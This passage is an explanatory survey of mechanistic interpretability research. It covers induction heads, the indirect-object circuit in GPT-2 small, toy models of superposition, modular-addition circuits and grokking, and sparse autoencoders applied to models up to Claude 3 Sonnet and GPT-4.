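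Model size may also affect how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all induction heads from three models that had to learn an artificial token pattern from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was contributing. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Similarly, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing more than three induction heads effectively disables the detection of repeated patterns, but that models can partly make up for missing heads when the repetition is semantic. It is well established that induction heads exist and matter, but the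 broad 2022 claim that they provide most in-context learning in models of any size now looks too strong for few-shot learning.

### Tracing a sentence through GPT-2 small

Induction heads are general-purpose components. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues instead tried to explain one complete behaviour in a model that had not been simplified for study. They worked mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

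The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple algorithm is to discard the name that occurs twice and output the other. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The two names' logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities, differed by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. This comparison ignores every other word the model could have produced. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores the predicted next token instead, and reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right.

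To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on one with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Sarah gave a ball to". The second sentence contains no repeated name and no correct answer. The researcher then runs the original again, but replaces the output of one head with what that head produced on the second sentence. Everything after that point runs normally. The effect of the head is

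effect = score difference in the original run − score difference in the patched run.

If patching a head lowers the difference from 3.5 to 1.0, the head's effect is 2.5, and it must have carried information about the names that the model needed. If the difference doesn't change, the head probably didn't matter for this task, or another head compensated for it.

Ordinary patching doesn't show whether an early head affects the model's output directly or through later heads, because changing the early head also changes every later head that reads from it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. This let them work backwards from the model's output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on.

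Only a few heads in the last layers had large direct effects. Three of them attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 across the three. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. They then used path patching to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", and found four heads in the middle layers that steer them away from the repeated name. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

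| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals a repeat |
| Induction | Signals the same repeat by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Passes the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
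| Negative name mover | Attends to a name and lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if researchers remove the name movers |

The induction heads in this circuit mostly output the position of the first "John" rather than the name, whereas those in the two-layer models predict the next word. The team showed this by replacing the combined output of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Using output from sentences where the position signal differed caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads causes. Using output from sentences that had another name in the same position caused less than 8% of it. So knowing what a head does on random tokens isn't enough to know what it does in a particular sentence.

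### How complete the circuit was

Wang and colleagues tested their account more rigorously than most earlier work. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names, and the remaining 26 heads still produced 87% of the original score difference. But this test, which they called faithfulness, is easy to pass, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's average score difference.

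An ablation can make an important head look useless. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little took over the copying. The team suspected that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

The researchers therefore also tested whether the circuit and the full model stay similar when both lose the same heads. They stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole classes. But when a search algorithm picked the heads that would make the two differ most, it found sets for which the circuit's and the model's score differences were up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original score difference of 3.56, so the circuit is missing something important. The team also left the MLP layers alone, although the model fails the task without the MLP layers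 after the first. Later circuits have rarely been complete either. Barez and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

The account led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

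In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. The task has since become a standard test for new methods, including ones that find circuits automatically. It may now be too well known for some of these uses, because an AI agent could recall the circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

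### The case for continuity

Much of this looked familiar to researchers who had studied language models for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that once researchers applied the circuits approach to language, its goals and methods directly continued those of an existing field.

By the end of 2019, researchers knew that attention heads specialise and had used ablation to find out which ones matter. Kevin Clark and colleagues described heads in BERT whose attention follows grammatical relations, and others that attend to the previous token. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues catalogued the recurring attention patterns in BERT's heads. Elena Voita and colleagues removed heads from a translation model to test which ones were necessary.

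The history of activation patching also supports this argument. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig and colleagues took the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug might prevent heart attacks directly or by lowering blood pressure, in which case blood pressure is a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and output to study gender bias. Also in 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs to test whether a model's internal steps matched those of a logical algorithm. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method.

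Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a popular guide Nanda wrote in 2022 wrongly credited activation patching to ROME, a method for editing facts in GPT models that Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published the same year. The guide also classed ROME as outside mechanistic interpretability, even though ROME uses activation patching.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) adapts a method first developed for image generators. In 2020 Bau and colleagues published a way to rewrite the rules that an image generator follows. They treated one layer as a memory in which an input pattern (the key, such as the top of a tower) retrieves an output pattern (the value, which determines what the generator draws there). They then calculated a small change to the layer's weights that gives one key a new value and disturbs the others as little as possible. This could make a generator put trees on top of towers.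 ROME applies the same idea to an MLP layer in a language model. The key now represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the new value makes the model place it in Rome. The researchers used patching to find which layers to edit. Language models also gave them facts to edit, which image generators don't have in the same form.

The two communities mostly worked apart until 2023. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers published on blogs and forums, and many established researchers didn't know their work existed. When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, established researchers complained publicly about reinvented tools. Yonatan Belinkov, for instance, objected that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant research. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report that the newcomers said their detailed accounts of mechanisms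 gave deeper insight into what models do, and think the conflict eventually helped because both sides re-examined their methods. Saphra also co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which treats both lines of work as parts of one history.

### What the earlier field had not explained

Saphra and Wiegreffe concede that earlier studies had described individual heads, whereas the work on induction heads explained how two heads interact. Cataloguing previous-token heads in BERT could show what they attend to but not what they are for. The work on two-layer models showed a use for them, since induction depends on the information they move. *Circuit Discovery*, a course page from David Bau's research group, draws a similar distinction between probing or patching parts of a model, which researchers had mostly done before, and tracing whole circuits for a task, which they began doing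 in 2022. Path patching, a modest extension of an existing tool, made that tracing possible.

In-context learning was also a newer subject. BERT fills in missing words, and its users normally retrained it for each task, so few-shot prompting rarely came up. Recurrent networks predict better with some context, but in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that these networks matched transformers only on the early tokens of a text and did worse on later ones. An induction head is well suited to predicting those later tokens because it can attend to a match hundreds of words back.

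However, none of this work required a large model. Induction heads form in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, which anyone with modest computing resources could have trained after 2017. GPT-2 small had been free to download since 2019. GPT-3 made in-context learning seem worth explaining, but the best explanation came from studying models thousands of times smaller.

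## Toy models of superposition and modular addition

MLP layers remained the main gap in Anthropic's account of transformers. Researchers had traced circuits in InceptionV1 from neurons with one clear meaning, but such neurons are rare in large language models, and neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. *Zoom In* had proposed superposition as the explanation, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore trained very small networks on simple data, where they could check whether superposition happens at all.

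Researchers had reasons to expect superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Language models can answer questions about little-known people, and there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons. Each comes up in far fewer than one in a million tokens, so two of them rarely come up together. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, which leaves room for extra features.

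### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network squeezes a list of n numbers, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each number in x stands for one feature, and zero means the feature is absent. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions. The list b holds one fixed number per feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

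The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, chosen by the researchers.

When the network had two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, a feature with the value 1 adds 0.31 to the reading for each neighbour and −0.81 to the reading for each of the other two. The table shows the readings before the network applies b and ReLU.

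| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, ReLU removes the negative readings and a slightly negative b reduces the two readings of 0.31. The trained network also makes its directions a little longer to offset the effect of b on A. When A and C are both active, the network fails badly because B has the highest reading even though it is absent. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more of the five are active together in only about 2% of cases. At 50%, this would rise to 81%, and the pentagon would be a poor arrangement.

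ReLU makes the difference here. For a similar network without it, the loss comes down to roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this case overlap never lowers their total, so the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active.

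### When a feature is dropped, separate or shared

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent one feature and ignore the other, with W = [1, 0] or W = [0, 1]. It can also represent both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], so that h is positive for one and negative for the other. ReLU then recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but the two partly cancel when both are active.

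The average loss of each option follows from the formula for L. Let p = 1 − S be the share of the time that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and I. If b fills in the average value of a missing feature, dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4) and dropping the first costs p/3 − p²/4. Opposite directions cost (1 + I)p²/6. For features that are active half the time, this gives:

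| Importance of second feature | Drop second | Drop first | Opposite directions | Best for the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.104 | 0.046 | Dropped |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.083 | Overlapped |
| 10 | 1.042 | 0.104 | 0.458 | Own dimension |

If the features are active only 10% of the time, opposite directions give the lowest loss in all three rows. For rare features, dropping one adds loss roughly proportional to p, while overlap adds loss proportional to p², because overlap causes errors only when both features are active. Superposition therefore becomes more advantageous as features become rarer.

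Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Researchers elsewhere reproduced these results and added complications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the loss exactly and found a fourth outcome, in which the network represents two common and important features as nearly the same direction. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the boundaries look quite different with another function in place of ReLU, so one can infer little about other networks from their exact positions.

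In larger toy networks, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The team thought this geometry looked too elegant to be true and might partly be a quirk of the setup. They were more confident about another experiment, in which a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron handled one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several. Many neurons fell between these two types, with one strong feature and a few weak ones, so they would seem to have a single meaning at their highest activations and a mixed one at lower activations. Researchers had already seen that pattern in language models.

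### What was new about superposition

Little of the underlying theory was new. Barez and colleagues point to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others that described concepts as patterns spread over many units. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a debt to this tradition but thought "distributed" had two meanings. Four neurons for shape and four for colour can represent 16 coloured shapes without superposition, by describing each with two independent features. Four on-off neurons can also represent the 16 items with a binary code, which stores more items than there are neurons but becomes ambiguous if two items appear together.

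*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to studies of word embeddings by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. Arora's group treated the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" as roughly a weighted sum of directions for its senses, and used sparse coding to recover those directions.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that David Donoho named in 2006, deals with recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Elhage and colleagues used its results to limit how much superposition their network could manage. To recover n features that are each active a share p of the time, m must be at least proportional to

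n × p × log(1/p).

If each feature is active on one in a thousand inputs, m dimensions can hold around 145m features, up to a constant factor. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, but the number of usable features grows only linearly, because adding features means more of them are active at once.

"Toy Models of Superposition" was the first paper to show clearly that ordinary training produces superposition and to explain when it does. Researchers could have trained its small networks years earlier, and polysemantic neurons in image classifiers had already raised the question. Language models made the question urgent because so few of their neurons had a single meaning. The paper also gave researchers a definite problem, recovering the feature directions from a trained model's activations, which they later tried to solve with sparse autoencoders.

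### Adding numbers on a circle

In the toy networks above, researchers chose the features and studied how training stored them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues instead chose a task and worked out what algorithm training had produced. They wanted to explain grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues had reported in 2022. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on all others, then abruptly learns to answer the others after much more training. Large language models also seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly, and Nanda and colleagues hoped to learn what happens before such a jump by studying a network they fully understood.

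The task was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the remaining pairs correctly.

Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because adding hours means adding angles, and a full turn returns the hand to the same position. The network similarly places each number a from 0 to 112 on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.

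First, the embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP parts then multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights compare this angle with that of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

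This equals 1, its maximum, when c is correct. The network does this at five frequencies and adds the results. The table shows why it needs more than one frequency, using 100 + 20 as an example and weighting the frequencies equally.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
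| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |

At frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The other frequencies separate them clearly.

### Checking the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. The embedding contained only six non-negligible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained over 90% of the variation in the neurons' activations along these directions.

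They also intervened to test whether the network used these frequencies. Deleting any one of the five from the output clearly raised the loss. Deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most circuits, including the one for indirect objects in GPT-2.

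Nanda and colleagues relied on existing tools and ideas. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues had found that networks which generalise on tasks such as modular addition arrange numbers in a circle. Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Nanda and colleagues showed how a network uses the circle to produce the answer, and used that knowledge to define two progress measures of their own.

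Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output except the five key frequencies. It falls as the circular algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network shifts to the circular algorithm.

These measures showed three phases of training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples and did not use the key frequencies. The circular algorithm formed between then and about 9,400 passes, although performance on new pairs hardly changed. In the third phase, the network lost what it had memorised and began to answer new pairs correctly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains in its summary of these results that the memorised answers were noise that had spoiled the general algorithm's output.

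The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that constantly pushes weights towards zero. The circular algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than a memorised table does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or similar pressure, the networks did not grok. The jump in performance was therefore the last stage of a gradual process. However, both measures require knowing the final frequencies, so researchers could use them to explain the jump afterwards but not to predict when it would happen.

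### Other networks add differently

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change to the network can produce another algorithm. They used remainders after division by 59 and replaced the attention weights with constants, which stops attention from multiplying its inputs. Networks trained this way still placed the numbers on a circle, but then took the point halfway between a and b. For a given answer, all such halfway points lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to tell which narrow slice of the circle a point falls in. The output for each frequency becomes

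|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the network, the new formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With only that circle, the network failed at the predicted distances between a and b. The full network reached high accuracy by combining several circles, each weak at different distances.

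When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they used the clock algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 12% or less of those with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

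*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also use a few frequencies to do modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes a separate progress measure for multiplication because its frequencies look so different from those for addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits for addition are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, the universality that *Zoom In* proposed may hold at the level of the algorithm even where the details of the circuits differ.

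### Does superposition in language models look like this?

Toy experiments published in 2022 proved that training can produce superposition. Because researchers could vary sparsity while keeping everything else fixed, they could also show that sparsity causes it. They could not show how common superposition is in production models. They had chosen the features that the toy networks learned to store, but they had no list of a language model's features to check against. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer, as their theory predicts. This is weak support, since they had designed the toy model to explain polysemantic neurons.

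The basic toy model gives every feature a single direction, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need at least two. They called a feature irreducible if it cannot be split either into two independent features or into two that never occur together. For example, a representation of location could be split into latitude and longitude if the two were independent. A circular feature cannot be split this way, because a point's horizontal position on the circle limits its possible vertical positions.

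"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" (Engels et al., 2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and searched the groups for irreducible features. In GPT-2, it found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, had circles for days and months. The paper also tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right.

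To test whether the models used the circles, the researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday on the circle, so positions between the days also have meaning. GPT-2 had the circles but answered almost none of the questions correctly, so finding a circle does not show that a model calculates with it.

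Engels and colleagues kept the idea of superposition but allowed features to have more than one dimension. In their version, an activation is a sum of many features that each occupy a small space, and these spaces are nearly at right angles to one another. They found few clear examples of multidimensional features besides those for dates, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

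*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) questions another assumption, that features occur independently and that any overlap between them is harmful. The paper found that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each one strengthens the reading of the others, while ReLU still removes false readings. This arrangement produces circles and clusters of related meanings, which researchers had seen in real language models but could not explain with the standard account. The arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay. The 2022 study had already reported that features which occur together end up side by side when there is no room to keep them at right angles, but most later work concentrated on the simpler case of independent features.

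*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental overlap from overlap that reflects a relationship. In its invented example, a model stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in one plane because their relationships matter to the game, and "heads" and "tails" along a separate line. A researcher who treated the five as unrelated directions would miss this structure. These results do not contradict the central claim of superposition, but they make it unlikely that real models contain the pentagons and tetrahedra found in the first toy networks.

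Researchers also have to check for algorithms such as circular addition in each model, and probably for each task. Circular addition has appeared in language models, but changing the strength of attention was enough to replace it in a one-layer network. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could add four months to January, but both failed when Engels and colleagues asked them for 5 + 3 (mod 7).

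## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers who wanted to recover feature directions from a real language model had to deal with superposition in a network they had not designed. Anthropic's researchers first tried to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why this failed. Single neurons still had several meanings even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible. The paper's explanation uses a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but has to split its prediction among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds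 to the first two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

The team decided to leave the language model as it was and separate the features afterwards, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation x from the model under study and tries to reproduce it as a sum of a few features. Its encoder computes a value for each feature:

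fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ).

There are usually many more features than numbers in x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the fixed numbers cᵢ and b to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of features, with a weight λ that researchers choose. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |dᵢ|, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values small and the directions long. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but work out what each one means afterwards from the texts that activate it.

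If we add a third direction for computer code, (−1, 0), to the earlier directions for French, (0.6, 0.8), and recipes, (0.8, −0.6), we have three features in a two-dimensional space. In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, the fixed numbers are zero and λ is 0.1.

| Text | Activation | French | Recipe | Code | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
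| French | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0.5 |
| French recipe | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 | (7, 1) | 1.0 |
| Code with French comments | (−2, 4) | 2 | 0 | 2 | (−0.8, 1.6) | 7.6 |

The third text contains French and code, each at strength 5, but their directions partly cancel, so the encoder underestimates both. These errors matter little if the two rarely occur together.

The penalty matters because different combinations of features can add up to the same activation. The activation (3, 4) is five times the French direction, but it is also eight times French plus four times recipe plus five times code. The first description has a penalty of 0.5 and the second 1.7, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the first, which uses one feature.

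The penalty also makes training settle on values that are slightly too low, an effect called shrinkage. For example, lowering the French value from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Several later variants address shrinkage. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k highest values for each activation. Gated autoencoders decide which features are active separately from how active they are. JumpReLU autoencoders set every value below a threshold to zero and leave the others alone. Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss to reduce a different fault, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on examples that a more specific feature covers. Transcoders imitate a layer's computation instead of copying its activations.

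### A method from the study of vision

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trace the idea to 1993, when Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang described signals as sparse sums of directions, chosen from a list with more directions than the signals have dimensions. In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed how to learn the list from the data. Their data were natural images, and the sparse features corresponded to cells in the visual part of the brain, which they wanted to explain. Interpretability researchers instead take their data from a network's neurons and look for features in it.

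Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used autoencoders to compress data in 2006, and others soon made them sparse. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used the penalty described above in 2011, and Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the TopK version in 2013. Early sparse autoencoders worked directly on images such as handwritten digits. They found interpretable features such as edges, according to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025).

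Like Arora's group, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors, turning them into longer, sparser vectors in 2015. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer's residual stream, treating all layers at once. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed sparse autoencoders as a remedy for superposition in 2022, soon after the toy models appeared.

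The method therefore predates 2023 and came from outside language model research. Bricken and colleagues also tried more sophisticated ways of learning these lists of features, called dictionaries. They chose autoencoders partly because autoencoders can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the language model cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's layers, so the model can probably access any feature the encoder recovers. Researchers prefer simple probes for the same reason.

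### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues started with what they called the simplest language model they did not understand, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They recorded 8 billion activations and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Researchers would not have found it by looking at single neurons. When they checked the 20 texts that most activate each neuron, they found only one Arabic example, for one neuron. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is important evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder trains only on activations and gets no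 information about how the rest of the model uses them.

To check more than a few chosen examples, Adam Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, which indicated a confident and consistent interpretation.

The number of features also affected what each one responded to. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. They call this division of one feature into several feature splitting.

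Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently obtained similar results in small models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They hoped the method would contribute to what Anthropic's researchers had called "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the model would not behave dangerously. They also reported that the autoencoders required orders of magnitude less computation than training the models.

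In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three autoencoders trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and kept dead features down to 7% by changing the training procedure.

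| Study | Model and location | Largest dictionary | Quality of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 131,072 | Keeps 94.5% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | 34 million | At least 65% of the variation in activations |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the residual stream | 16 million | Predictions as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation |

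These three measures are not comparable, and the choice between them makes a big difference. The first compares using the autoencoder's output with deleting the activations. Gao and colleagues calculated that their autoencoder would score 98.2% on a measure of that kind, because deleting the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to run GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. The answer was 10% of the computation spent on training GPT-4. They also acknowledged that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

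The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even with the largest autoencoder. They found that a dictionary was likely to include a concept once its number of live features roughly matched the inverse of the concept's frequency in the training text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features. They thought that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model had. Cunningham and colleagues had reported that the method took little computation on small models, but that was for finding only some of the features.

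### Features that the one-layer model lacked

Many features of the one-layer model represented a particular kind of word in a particular kind of text, such as nouns that follow "the" in writing about biology. Several features of Claude 3 Sonnet were more abstract. One responded to misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. To test its effect, the researchers clamped it, fixing its value regardless of the input. When the value was high, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program. When it was strongly negative, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

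Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers clamped it on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet output 3 and described the function as returning a sum. A corresponding feature seems unlikely in InceptionV1, which processed images rather than programs, or in a one-layer model, which can do little computation to determine what a function does before representing the result.

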